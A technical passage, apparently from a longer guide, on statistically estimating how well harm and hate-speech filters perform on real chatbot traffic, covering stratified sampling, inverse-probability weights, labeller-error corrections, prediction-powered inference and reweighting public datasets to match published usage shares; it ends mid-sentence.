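The models in the HateDay study date from August 2024 or earlier. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) uses 540,000 labelled tweets from the same day as HateDay, a third of them sampled with a preference for tweets with more likes and replies. Its annotators applied Twitter's own policy on hateful conduct, and 0.29 percent of tweets were hateful on average across languages. The change of definition is probably the main reason this was less than half of HateDay's figure. A narrower definition of harm can therefore lower a filter's precision even when the filter and the traffic stay the same.

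The retest used older models of the same kind and reported the score of the best one for each language. Average precision was 31 percent in French, 28 in Spanish, 21 in Portuguese, 12 in German, 11 in English, 8 in Arabic and Indonesian, and 2 in Turkish. These scores are slightly inflated because the researchers chose the best model for each language using the same tweets they scored it on.

Prevalence does not explain the differences in scores between languages. The annotators found 192 hateful tweets in the Turkish sample and 97 in the equally large Portuguese sample, yet the Turkish score was a tenth of the Portuguese one. These counts include the tweets chosen for their popularity, which the researchers left out when they scored the models. Unlike the drop from 40 to 9.4 percent, the Turkish result is good evidence of a weak model.

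The models did rank tweets usefully. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2 percent with the highest scores. A filter that flagged this top 3.2 percent would have a recall of about 50 percent and a false-positive rate of about 3 percent. Its precision would be about 4.5 percent at a prevalence of 0.29 percent, but 80 percent in a test set with 20 percent hate and the same kinds of posts. Tonneau and colleagues therefore recommend using such models to decide what human moderators read first.

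The retest also found that offensive posts made up 38 percent of the top 0.5 percent of tweets by score. That could occur even with a perfect ranking, because only 0.29 percent of tweets were hateful. About 42 percent of the top places would have to go to other tweets, and offensive posts would naturally rank next. Stronger evidence of poor ranking is that precision stayed low even among the very highest scores, which means the models placed many harmless tweets above hateful ones.

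The researchers also tried GPT-5.1, a general-purpose language model from 2025, without training it for the task. It reached high recall only with very low precision. The instructions may partly explain this, because they defined hate to include "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group, while the annotators looked for direct attacks and incitement to violence. Some of the false positives could be posts that fit the instructions but not the policy. GPT-5.1 is also no longer current, so the result is weak evidence about what a newer model could do with the right policy in its instructions.

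## Drawing and labelling a sample of live traffic

A company that can read its own logs can test its filter on its own traffic instead of guessing how a public dataset differs from it. It can sample the traffic, have people label the sample, and compare their labels with the filter's decisions. Labelling enough traffic is expensive, because a simple random sample contains very little harm. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04 percent of the prompts they sampled from OpenAI's traffic and hateful threats in 0.017 percent. At those rates, annotators would read about 2,500 prompts for each case of self-harm and 5,900 for each hateful threat, so finding 100 hateful threats would take almost 600,000 labels.

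Even these percentages are uncertain. In an experiment in the same paper, a random sample of about 6,000 prompts contained 0.09 percent self-harm and 0.03 percent hateful threats, or roughly five and two prompts, respectively.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05 percent of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.15 percent of users active in a given week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The product and the definition had both changed since the earlier figure of 0.04 percent, so its closeness to the 0.05 percent figure means little. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can have a large effect on numbers this low.

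### Three ways to choose conversations

Markov and colleagues wanted training data, so they looked for harm more efficiently. They took a large random batch of traffic, scored it with their latest filter, and chose prompts for annotators in three ways:

- at random from the whole batch
- at random from the prompts that scored above a threshold
- by taking the prompts with scores closest to 0.5, where the filter was least certain

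About 40 percent of the prompts chosen this way were harmful in some category, compared with 3.4 percent of a purely random sample.

Only the first method can give an unbiased estimate of prevalence or recall by itself. The second can show how many high-scoring prompts are harmful, but not how many prompts below the threshold are. Weighting can't correct the bias in the third, because a prompt that scored 0.1 had no chance of selection.

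OpenAI's team also weighted each group of prompts in the combined selection by the square root of its size, so that large groups did not dominate. A group 100 times larger than another would supply only 10 times as many prompts. This adds variety to training data, but a tester would have to undo the weighting before estimating anything about traffic.

A tester who mixes methods should therefore record how each conversation was selected. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark made from long-running real conversations, calculates every rate that describes the traffic from the proportional sample alone. It keeps the cases that the researchers searched for separate, because a pooled figure would describe neither group.

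### Weighting each label

The extra harmful cases are still useful if every conversation had a known chance of selection above zero. Call this chance π. A conversation with a π of 1 in 20 stands for 20 conversations, so its label counts 20 times. In general, each label gets a weight of 1/π, which statisticians call an inverse-probability weight, and

estimated recall = total weight of harmful conversations that the filter flagged / total weight of all harmful conversations

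The simplest way to set these chances is stratified sampling. The tester sorts conversations into strata, such as bands of the filter's score, and draws a random sample from each.

Suppose a filter processes 1,000,000 conversations and flags 2,000. Annotators label 1,000 of the flagged conversations and find 600 harmful. They also label 1,000 of the unflagged ones and find 1 harmful. Pooling these labels gives a recall of 600 in 601, or 99.8 percent. But each labelled conversation represents 2 conversations if it was flagged and 998 if it was not. The filter therefore caught an estimated 1,200 harmful conversations and missed an estimated 998, a recall of about 55 percent.

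That estimate depends on a single conversation. Finding one harmful case in a sample of 1,000 is compatible with 25 to about 5,500 missed conversations, so recall could be anywhere from 18 to 98 percent.

If the annotators had found no harm among the unflagged conversations, estimated recall would have been 100 percent, but true recall could still have been much lower. If a share *q* of the unflagged conversations is harmful, the chance of finding none in *n* labels is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, or about e^(−*qn*). This chance falls to 5 percent when *qn* is about 3, so a sample with no harmful cases is still compatible with rates up to about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. Here that is 3 in 1,000, or about 3,000 missed conversations, which would make recall about 29 percent.

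Lawyers have the same problem when they search millions of documents for the ones relevant to a lawsuit. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, points out that people who evaluate their own search have a perverse incentive to label fewer documents, since a small sample is less likely to include a relevant document the search missed. In one of Webber's examples, a search finds 1,000 of 4,000 relevant documents, and the evaluator labels 100 of the retrieved documents and 100 of the rest. True recall is 25 percent, but the estimate averages 31 percent. About one time in 20, the sample of unretrieved documents contains nothing relevant and the estimate is 100 percent.

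### The lowest band

Sampling more heavily from a middle band, the unflagged conversations with the highest scores, helps the tester find harmful conversations that the filter missed. For example, the tester could label 1,000 of the 20,000 highest-scoring unflagged conversations and 3,000 of the remaining 978,000.

| Band | Conversations | Labelled | Found harmful | Each label stands for | Estimated harmful | Plausible range |
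|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 1,000 | 600 | 2 | 1,200 | 1,160 to 1,240 |
| Just below the threshold | 20,000 | 1,000 | 40 | 20 | 800 | 570 to 1,080 |
| Everything else | 978,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 326 | 0 | 0 to 980 |

The estimated recall is 1,200 out of 2,000, or 60 percent. By the rule of three, the lowest band could still contain about 980 harmful conversations, which would lower recall to about 40 percent.

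The design also used more labels, so it should be compared with 4,000 random labels from all the unflagged conversations. Those would have found about three harmful cases, which is compatible with a recall of 35 to 89 percent. With the bands, taking the best and worst ends of both unflagged ranges gives 37 to 68 percent. The middle band considerably lowers the upper limit on recall but barely raises the lower limit.

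The lower limit depends mostly on the lowest band because each label there represents so many conversations. One more harmful case in that band would reduce the estimated recall from 60 to 52 percent, while one more in the middle band would reduce it by less than a percentage point. To show that the lowest band contains no more than 100 harmful conversations, the tester would need to label about 29,000 conversations from it and find none harmful.

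Testers may be able to reduce the labelling work by first moving suspicious conversations out of the lowest band. They can use another model's score, a keyword or a user's complaint to move a conversation to a higher band, as long as they still sample the conversations left in the lowest one. These signals help most when they pick up harm that the filter misses.

Automatic methods of dividing up the labels can assign too few to the lowest band. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Merad, Martinon and Raki, 2026) presents a software library that includes Neyman allocation, a standard method that gives more labels to bands that are large or have more varied labels. Since people haven't labelled the conversations yet, the software measures the variation in a model's labels instead. If the model marks nothing in the lowest band as harmful, the variation there is zero and the band gets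 no human labels. A tester should set a minimum number of labels for that band by hand.

A rough starting point is to use about 20 percent of the labels on retrieved documents and 80 percent on the rest. In Webber's simulations, this split kept the interval for recall reasonably narrow for searches of different quality, although it made precision harder to estimate. Webber also found that the usual normal approximation works badly when misses are rare. In simulated legal searches, its 95 percent intervals contained the true recall only 86 percent of the time, and for one real search the upper limit was 107 percent. Webber recommends simulating many plausible counts of relevant documents in each part, calculating recall for each simulation, and reporting the middle 95 percent of the results.

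### Sampling in proportion to a score

Instead of sorting items into a few bands, a tester can let each one's chance of selection rise smoothly with a score. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest does this. Every day for over a year, the company has estimated what share of views went to posts that break a given policy. A post's chance of selection is proportional to

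views × (score^γ + ε)

where the score comes from a safety model and γ controls how strongly the sample favors high scores. The small constant ε keeps every chance above zero. Pinterest then weights the labels to reverse the tilt, so the score affects which posts annotators see but doesn't count as evidence that a post is harmful.

In three policy areas, this method found 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone, with the same number of labels. An outdated score makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. When Dobi and colleagues made the score much less accurate in a simulation, the bias stayed below 0.3 percent of the true value, but the interval became 63 percent wider.

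Tilting the sample too strongly toward high-scoring posts widens the interval. In the simulation, raising γ from 0 to 1 nearly halved the interval's width. At a γ of 4, the interval was almost three times as wide as at 1, even though a fifth of the sampled posts were violations. At that setting, a post that scores 0.9 is about 6,600 times as likely to be sampled as an equally popular post that scores 0.1. When a low-scoring violation is sampled, its weight is so large that it dominates the estimate.

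This matters more for recall than for prevalence. The harmful items a filter misses are by definition ones it gave low scores, so a sample that favours items the filter scored highly would rarely include them. It is better to use a different model's scores, and safer to favour high-scoring items only moderately.

Another option is to use a score to choose items within each stratum. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) tested this on six datasets in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*. On images of handwritten digits, where the classifier was wrong 1 percent of the time, 100 labels chosen this way gave as accurate an estimate of the error rate as about 900 random ones. On a small breast cancer dataset, sampling by score alone did slightly worse than random sampling, while combining scores with strata did 1.65 times as well. On another dataset,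 the score alone was clearly better than the combination. These tests estimated the overall error rate, which for a harm filter would mostly reflect false positives, so the gains for recall could be quite different.

### Harm that nothing retrieved

Testers can safely use a keyword list to raise a conversation's chance of selection, but conversations without a listed word must still have some chance of being selected. Suppose 100 conversations are harmful and 70 of them contain a word on the list. The filter catches 63 of those 70 but only 3 of the other 30. A tester who labels only the keyword matches will report a recall of 90 percent, when the true figure is 66 percent.

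Many hate-speech datasets have this problem, according to Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021), in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*. To find hate that uses none of the familiar words, they started from a random sample of tweets. They trained five kinds of model on each of five older datasets, and had people label a random selection of the tweets that at least one model rated as likely to be hateful. Existing detectors did much worse on the new dataset. Part of the drop may have come from the harmless tweets, since at least one model had wrongly rated each of them as likely to be hateful.

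The method still leaves out tweets that every model scored low. Rahman and colleagues also report that active learning, in which a model repeatedly chooses what people label next, could find about 80 percent of the hateful content at half the cost. But they measured this on the dataset they had collected, so the 80 percent doesn't account for hate that all the original models missed.

The same mistake can affect checks on annotators. Markov and colleagues audited their annotators by rereading, in each category, 10 examples that the annotators had labelled harmful and 10 that the model had scored above 50 percent. They meant to estimate the annotators' recall from the second group, but the audit would miss any kind of harm that both the annotators and the model overlooked. ToxicChat's test has a similar gap, because Perspective had cleared nearly half the messages before anyone read them.

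User reports are no substitute for sampling either. At Pinterest, the measured prevalence of violations correlates only weakly with the number of confirmed reports.

### When the labeller is wrong

All the calculations so far assume perfect labels. Suppose instead that 0.1 percent of conversations are harmful, and that a labeller, human or model, recognizes 90 percent of those but also labels 0.5 percent of harmless conversations as harmful. In 100,000 conversations, the labeller would correctly mark 90 as harmful and wrongly mark about 500, so most of its harmful labels would be wrong, as with a filter's flags.

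These mistakes distort the recall estimate most in the lowest band. In the three-band example, this labeller would mark about 15 of the 3,000 conversations labelled there as harmful, even if none were. Each labelled conversation in that band represents 326 in the traffic, so the mistakes would add about 4,900 misses that never happened and cut the estimated recall from 60 to 17 percent.

Experts could reread the 15 conversations labelled harmful in an afternoon, which would remove most of the false positives. This wouldn't find harmful conversations that the labeller missed. To estimate how many were missed, the experts also need to reread a random sample of the conversations labelled harmless.

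Language models can produce far more false positives than this. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 model configurations as judges of conversations with AI companions, and their false-positive rates ranged from 3 to 90 percent. At a prevalence of 0.1 percent, even a 3 percent rate would produce about 30 false positives for every real harm. The rate would probably be lower on ordinary traffic, where few conversations look like emotional crises, and newer models may do better. Pinterest, which uses language models for most of its labelling, designs their instructions mainly to reduce false positives.

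If the tester knows how often the labeller errs, a formula can correct the prevalence. Let *r* be the labeller's recall and *f* its false-positive rate. The labeller is in effect another filter, and the prevalence it measures is its flag rate. Solving the earlier flag-rate equation for the true prevalence gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

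true prevalence = (measured prevalence − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

In the example, the measured prevalence is 0.59 percent. Subtracting 0.5 and dividing by 0.895 gives back the true 0.1 percent.

The correction is unreliable when harm is rare, because it takes the difference between two nearly equal numbers. Suppose the tester estimated *f* from 25 mistakes on 5,000 harmless conversations. The true rate could be from 0.32 to 0.74 percent, and the corrected prevalence from zero to 0.3 percent. At the upper end of the range for *f*, the formula gives a negative prevalence. Dobi and colleagues therefore put most of their checking effort into harmless posts. Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected figure on its internal dashboards. It applies the correction once *f* reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the gap between model and human labels is large enough to look like a real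 trend.

A labeller's error rates may also not carry over to another set of conversations. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the correction to language models that grade other models' answers. The method allows the share of correct answers to change between datasets but assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case where they did not. For one judge, *r* − *f* was 0.09 on one model's biology answers and 0.38 on another's. Since the formula divides by *r* − *f*, a small value magnifies every other error. Using one set of error rates for both models could lead to a confident conclusion that the worse model is better.

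For a harm filter, the equivalent mistake would be to measure the labeller's error rates on flagged conversations and apply them to unflagged ones. Flagged harmless conversations tend to be borderline, so the labeller probably makes more false reports on them. The tester should measure *r* and *f* separately in each band, on randomly chosen conversations. This is hard in the lowest band, which may contain too few harmful conversations to measure *r*.

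### Combining human and model labels

Prediction-powered inference is a newer way to use cheap model labels without trusting them. A model labels every conversation in a large sample, and people label a random part of it. The estimate is

average model label over the whole sample + average of (human label − model label) over the part that people read

The second term estimates the model's bias and removes it, so a bad model widens the interval but doesn't bias the estimate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples this method is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction. The proof requires that items for human labelling be chosen purely at random, so a convenience sample of old labels isn't enough.

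Merad and colleagues tested combining a model's labels with expert labels on 568 conversations in which experts had judged whether an AI assistant's behavior was risky. The experts labelled the behavior risky in 52.5 percent of the conversations, and the model did so in 65.5 percent. Combining the model's labels with 100 expert labels gave an estimate as precise as one from 143 to 157 expert labels alone, depending on the sampling design.

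This agrees with a rule of thumb from *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) that the share of human labels saved is about R², the square of the correlation between the model's labels and the human ones. The correlation in the experiment was 0.59, so R² is 0.35, and 100 human labels combined with the model's labels should give about the same precision as 150 human labels alone.

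The saving is much smaller when harm is rare. The labeller from the previous example has a recall of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent. On a balanced set, its R² is about 0.81, so its labels would replace four-fifths of the human ones. At a prevalence of 0.1 percent, its R² is only 0.14, because most of the items it flags as harmful are harmless.

The basic formula can give a wider margin of error than the human labels alone. Suppose this model labels 100,000 unflagged conversations and marks 590 as harmful. People read a random 2,000 of them, including 12 that the model marked. They agree with the model on 2 of the 12 and find no other harmful conversations. The model therefore wrongly marked 10 of the 2,000, or 0.50 percent, so the estimate is 0.59 − 0.50, or 0.09 percent. Its margin of error is about 0.31 percentage points, compared with 0.14 for the 2,000 human labels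 alone under the same approximation. PPI++, a refined version, avoids this problem by multiplying the model's contribution by a number chosen to minimize the variance, which would be about 0.15 here.

It would be better to use the model's labels to sort the conversations into bands before people read them. With the same 2,000 labels, people could read all 590 conversations the model marked as harmful and 1,410 of the rest. If they confirmed harm in 90 of the marked conversations and found none in the others, they could estimate prevalence at between 0.09 and 0.30 percent. A random sample of 2,000 with two harmful conversations would give a wider range, from 0.01 to 0.36 percent.

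The intervals are less reliable when harm is rare. Most of these methods rely on the normal approximation, and Merad and colleagues recommend at least 50 human labels in each stratum. That is probably too few for a stratum with one harmful conversation in 1,000, where a sample of 50 would usually include no harmful conversations. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which presents a method that adapts its choice of what to label as it goes, reports that on one dataset of rare events its intervals contained the true value far less often than they should have.

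Repeating the estimate raises the chance of a false alarm. If a team compares a fresh 95 percent interval with its tolerance every week, and the true rate is exactly at the tolerance, the team has about a 73 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The library that Merad and colleagues built includes intervals that stay valid however often the team checks, but these account only for sampling error. At Pinterest, day-to-day changes often come from inconsistent labelling or shifts in topic, which extra labels don't fix.

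### Conversations the team may not read

Privacy rules can exclude part of the traffic from the sample. Some users delete their conversations or opt out of review, and some business contracts forbid staff to read any conversations. OpenAI's study of replayed traffic, for example, excluded some conversations. Weighting the readable conversations can't show what the excluded ones contain, because those had no chance of being selected. A model can label them where the rules allow it, but this doesn't fully solve the problem because nobody can check the model's labels against human ones.

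A tester can at least work out how much the exclusions might matter. Suppose the million conversations in the earlier example contain 2,000 harmful ones and the filter catches 60 percent of them. Another 100,000 conversations are excluded. If 1 percent of those are harmful and the filter catches only 30 percent of them, recall over all the traffic is 50 percent. If the operator keeps the filter's decisions, it may also be able to compare flag rates without reading any conversations. A much higher flag rate among the excluded conversations would suggest that they differ from the rest, though a similar rate wouldn't prove that they are alike.

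Masking personal details is less drastic but can also distort the results. Markov and colleagues masked them before scoring the prompts. Once the name and address are gone, annotators may judge a request to harass a named person harmless, and a filter that scores the masked text may miss it. When testing the filter, the team should keep the score from the original conversation and treat recall on harassment and stalking as uncertain if annotators see only the masked version.

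## Weighting a dataset to resemble deployed traffic

Researchers outside a company usually can't sample its logs, but the company may have published the share of its traffic on each topic. If so, they can weight a public dataset so that each topic counts as much as it does in the traffic. This corrects an error rate for differences in the mix of topics, but not for differences between conversations on the same topic, which may matter more.

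### Post-stratification

The simplest method is post-stratification. The tester sorts the dataset into groups, measures the filter's error rate in each, and averages those rates using the groups' shares of traffic:

weighted rate = *W*₁*p*₁ + *W*₂*p*₂ + … + *W*ₖ*p*ₖ

*W* is a group's share of traffic, and *p* is the filter's error rate on that group in the dataset. In this invented example, a dataset from a free demo has far more role-play than the product's traffic.

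| Group | False-positive rate | Share of demo | Share of deployed traffic | Weight per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 2.0% | 50% | 10% | 0.20 |
| Coding | 0.1% | 20% | 40% | 2.00 |
| Everyday questions | 0.3% | 30% | 50% | 1.67 |

With the demo's shares, the false-positive rate is 0.5 × 2.0 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 1.11 percent. With the deployed shares, it is 0.1 × 2.0 + 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.39 percent. Weighting each conversation by the value in the last column, which is its group's share of traffic divided by the group's share of the demo, also gives 0.39 percent.

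Strictly, the topic shares used to correct a false-positive rate should be shares of harmless traffic, but nearly all traffic is harmless, so overall shares are close enough. Recall is harder to correct because it depends on the mix of topics among harmful conversations. A topic that makes up 1 percent of traffic could account for half of those conversations. None of the usage studies discussed below reports that mix, so they can help correct a false-positive rate but not recall.

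The groups can combine several characteristics if the tester knows the traffic share of every combination. Ten topics, five languages and three lengths make 150 groups. A dataset of 10,000 conversations would have an average of about 67 per group, and at a false-positive rate of 0.3 percent, most groups would contain no false positives. Sarig and colleagues also warn that a group with very few members can get very large weights, so that a handful of conversations dominates the result.

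### How much precision the weights cost

Unequal weights usually make an estimate less precise. The standard rule of thumb comes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Suppose the demo dataset has 10,000 harmless conversations. The weights add up to 10,000 and their squares add up to about 16,530, so weighting reduces the effective sample size by about 40 percent, to about 6,050.

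Kish's formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to the outcome. That is false here, because most of the false positives are in role-play and the demo has plenty of role-play. A tester who knows the error rate in each group can calculate the variance directly by summing *W*²*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* over the groups, where *n* is the number of conversations in the group. The resulting standard error is 0.06 percentage points, about the same as for 10,500 random conversations from the traffic, so the weighted demo is slightly more precise than a random sample of its own size. If role-play and coding swapped error rates, the demo would be only as precise as about 5,200 random conversations, because it has little coding. Kish's formula is useful for a first look at a set of weights, but the direct calculation is easy and much more informative.

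Neither calculation allows for bias. They show how much the estimate would vary by chance if the weights had made the dataset fully representative.

### Raking, propensity weights and multilevel models

A company might publish the share of its traffic in each topic and each language, such as 10 percent role-play and 40 percent English, without saying how many role-play conversations are in Spanish. Raking can weight a dataset using only these separate shares. It adjusts the weights to match the topic shares, then adjusts them again to match the language shares. The second adjustment slightly disturbs the match on topic, so both steps are repeated until the weights barely change.

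| Group | Demo | After matching topic | After matching language | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play, English | 40% | 8.0% | 5.2% | 6.2% |
| Role-play, other languages | 10% | 2.0% | 3.2% | 3.8% |
| Other topics, English | 30% | 54.0% | 34.8% | 33.8% |
| Other topics, other languages | 20% | 36.0% | 56.8% | 56.2% |

The final shares match both totals, but the split of role-play between English and other languages is partly a guess, because raking preserves the demo's tendency for role-play to be in English more often than other topics are. If the filter wrongly flags 1 percent of English role-play, 5 percent of role-play in other languages and 0.2 percent of everything else, the raked estimate of the overall rate is 0.43 percent. If nine-tenths of the role-play in the traffic is really in other languages, the true rate is 0.64 percent, and no one could detect the mistake from the published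 totals. For this reason, Sarig and colleagues advise against using raked weights to draw conclusions about a subgroup when the full cross-table is available.

In propensity weighting, the tester pools the dataset with a random sample of traffic and trains a model to predict which of the two each conversation came from. If the model gives a conversation a probability *p* of coming from the dataset, its weight is (1 − *p*)/*p*. In the first example, pooling 10,000 conversations from the demo with 10,000 from the traffic gives 2,000 coding conversations from the demo and 4,000 from the traffic. For a coding conversation, *p* is therefore one-third and the weight is 2, the same as before. The model can use many characteristics of a conversation at once, including continuous ones such as length, without dividing the data into tiny groups.

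Someone who has only summary figures can't use this method, though a company could run the model on its own logs and release just the weights. The characteristics the model uses also need to be chosen carefully. A model that uses the chatbot's answers could recognize conversations from a 2023 demo by the old chatbot's style, and would then find almost none that resembled current traffic. If the filter reads only prompts, that style doesn't affect its errors, so including it would make the weights more extreme without removing any bias. Sarig and colleagues' software limits extreme weights by trimming them and penalizing complicated models, but this leaves some bias.

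Multilevel regression with post-stratification is another way to handle small groups. The tester fits a model that predicts the filter's errors from characteristics such as topic and language, and that uses data from similar groups to adjust the estimates for groups with little data. Suppose the dataset has 20 coding conversations in Spanish and one is wrongly flagged. The group's own false-positive rate is 5 percent, while the rate in similar groups is about 1 percent. If the model gives the similar groups as much influence as 180 conversations, its estimate is (1 + 1.8)/200, or 1.4 percent. The model estimates this influence from how much the groups differ overall. The tester then averages the predicted rates using the traffic shares, as in ordinary post-stratification.

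| Method | What the tester must know about traffic | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Post-stratification | The share of every combination of characteristics | Small groups with large weights |
| Raking | The share of each characteristic separately | Combinations partly copied from the dataset |
| Propensity weighting | Characteristics of individual conversations, for all traffic or a random sample | Depends on a good model of how the dataset and traffic differ |
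| Multilevel regression with post-stratification | The share of every combination of characteristics | Depends on a good model of the filter's errors |

All four methods also require the tester to sort the dataset's conversations in the same way as the traffic.

### Where the traffic shares could come from

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish breakdowns of how people use their chatbots. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) provide the most convenient one for weighting a public dataset in *How People Use ChatGPT*. They sampled about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, took one message from each, and had a language model sort the messages into 24 categories. They published the model's instructions and classifications of 100,000 WildChat messages, so a tester can compare WildChat with ChatGPT in the same categories.

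The dataset and the traffic figures must use the same categories. Chatterji and colleagues classify 0.4 percent of messages as games and role-play and 4.2 percent as programming, but they count fiction as a kind of writing. A role-play group that included fiction would therefore get far too little weight if it were assigned the 0.4 percent figure. If the categories matched those in the invented example, and everything else counted as everyday questions, the filter's false-positive rate on ChatGPT would be 0.30 percent. Kish's effective sample size would fall to about 3,300, because nearly all the weight would go to the 3,000 everyday questions.

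The study left out business accounts, logged-out users, users who had opted out of model training, and users who gave their age as under 18. It also left out deleted conversations and banned accounts. The last two exclusions probably change the overall topic shares very little, but they probably remove a much larger part of the harmful use.

The shares can also change quickly. Between July 2024 and July 2025, writing fell from 36 to 24 percent of ChatGPT use, and technical help fell from 12 to about 5 percent. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) has figures up to September 2026 but still excludes business accounts and the coding agent Codex. OpenAI says the dataset "likely underrepresents business and technical use cases."

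These newer figures are less detailed. In the guide to the first version of Signals, OpenAI describes a sample of 100,000 messages a month, sorted into only seven published topics. One topic combines programming with arithmetic, and another combines role-play with greetings and personal reflection. The tables cross topic with age, the typical gender of the user's first name, US state, and whether the message was for work. Public chat datasets rarely record a user's age or name, so the work table is the most useful. A tester could use it to post-stratify jointly on topic and whether a message was for work, but would need other figures to account for language or length.

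Coding's share of Claude use depends heavily on what one counts. Chatterji and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic study in which programming made up 33 percent of work-related conversations, and they attribute part of the difference from ChatGPT to the kinds of people who use each product. The Decoder reported 35 percent for February 2026, from a sample that mixed the chat app with direct use of the model by other software. In its March report, Anthropic (2026) found that coding was moving from the app to this direct use. In June, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations by what Claude had produced, and code and other technical work made up about a sixth of them. That figure covers the chat app and Cowork, a product for longer tasks, but not the coding tool Claude Code. A tester who took 35 percent as the share of coding in the chat app alone could easily give coding too much weight.

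Traffic shares from a single day would be a poor guide to a whole month, as figures in Anthropic's June report show. Personal use rose from about 35 percent of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50 percent at weekends. On April 14, the day before the US tax deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

More fundamentally, these categories mostly describe what kind of help people want or what the chatbot produces, rather than how sensitive the subject is. OpenAI's category for specific information, for example, could include both the date of a battle and the lethal dose of a medicine. A harm filter would treat those questions very differently, so the tester needs groups that separate them. A company could help a lot even by publishing only how much of its traffic concerns each of a few sensitive subjects, such as security research,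 infectious disease and suicide.

### Two conditions for the weights to work

Correct traffic shares are not enough. Sarig and colleagues set out two assumptions that weighting needs, which for a filter amount to the following:

- Every group that occurs in the traffic also occurs in the dataset.
- Within a group, whether a conversation got into the dataset is unrelated to whether the filter makes a mistake on it.

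The first condition fails if the product does agentic work, in which an AI system carries out long tasks with tools, and the demo has none. Suppose agentic work is 20 percent of traffic and the other three groups share the rest in the same proportions as before. The overall false-positive rate is then 0.8 × 0.39 percent plus 0.2 times the rate for agentic work. If the agentic rate is 0.3 percent, the overall rate is 0.37 percent, and if it is 3 percent, the overall rate is 0.91 percent. Weighting can't supply the missing rate, because the dataset has no agentic conversations to weight. Sarig and colleagues compare this to learning about North America from a survey of the United States, which can't be adjusted to represent Canadians. A tester who rescales the three known shares to add up to 100 percent will still report 0.39 percent, in effect assuming that agentic work has the same rate as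 everything else. It is better to report the result for the 80 percent that the dataset covers, and treat the rest as unknown or put bounds on it.

OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that 7.8 percent of ChatGPT messages involve images or other media. A text-only dataset contains none of these messages, even if it includes many requests to write prompts for an image generator.

The second condition fails if the filter makes more mistakes on the product's coding conversations than on the demo's. If its actual false-positive rate on the product's coding conversations is 0.5 percent instead of 0.1 percent, the overall rate is 0.1 × 2.0 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.55 percent. The weighted estimate is still 0.39 percent, even though every weight is correct.

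The filter's false flag rate on coding conversations could easily differ between the demo and the product if professionals use the product for security work and demo visitors mostly write small scripts. Suppose the filter wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless security conversations and 0.05 percent of other harmless coding conversations. If security makes up 1 percent of harmless coding conversations in the demo and 9 percent in the product, the overall false flag rate for coding is about 0.1 percent in the demo and 0.5 percent in the product. The tester could fix this by treating security as a separate group, provided they knew its share of the product's traffic.

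The demo would contain only 20 security conversations, with one false positive among them, which is compatible with a true rate from 0.1 to 25 percent. Each of the 20 conversations would have a weight of 18, so this uncertainty alone could put the overall estimate anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.3 percent. Finer groups make the second condition more believable, but they make the first harder to meet and leave less data in each group. A multilevel model could narrow the range by using data from other coding conversations, but in this example those are a bad guide to security work.

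Weighting by type of output can treat very different conversations as interchangeable, even when the categories are detailed. In Anthropic's June report, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. A filter that checks every exchange would have many more chances to make a mistake in the chat or Cowork conversation.

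### Why a larger dataset barely helps

In the last example, a security-heavy product had an actual false-positive rate of 0.55 percent, but the estimate from broad groups was 0.39 percent. Counting both this bias and random error, the estimate from 10,000 demo conversations is about as accurate as one from 1,900 random conversations from the product. Using a million conversations from the same demo would raise that equivalent only to about 2,100, because the bias would be the same.

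Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error of an unweighted average when the dataset is part of the population it should represent, such as conversations that a product's own users chose to publish:

error = ρ × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × σ

The error is the dataset's average minus the true average. Applied to a false-positive rate, the terms on the right are:

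- *f*, the fraction of all harmless conversations in the traffic that are in the dataset (here *f* is not the false-positive rate)
- σ, the standard deviation of the outcome across all harmless traffic, which for a false-positive rate *p* is √(*p*(1 − *p*))
- ρ, the correlation, across all harmless traffic, between being in the dataset and being wrongly flagged

To derive the formula, let *R* be 1 for conversations in the dataset, let *G* be 1 for conversations that the filter wrongly flags, and let each be 0 otherwise. The dataset's average of *G* is the average of *RG* over all traffic divided by *f*, the average of *R*. Subtracting the true average of *G* leaves the covariance of *R* and *G*, divided by *f*. The covariance is the correlation times both standard deviations, and the standard deviation of *R* is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). Dividing this product by *f* gives the formula.

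In a random sample, ρ would be zero apart from chance. To see how much a small correlation matters, compare the squared error with the variance of a simple random sample, which is about σ²/*n* when the sample is a tiny part of the traffic. The two are equal when

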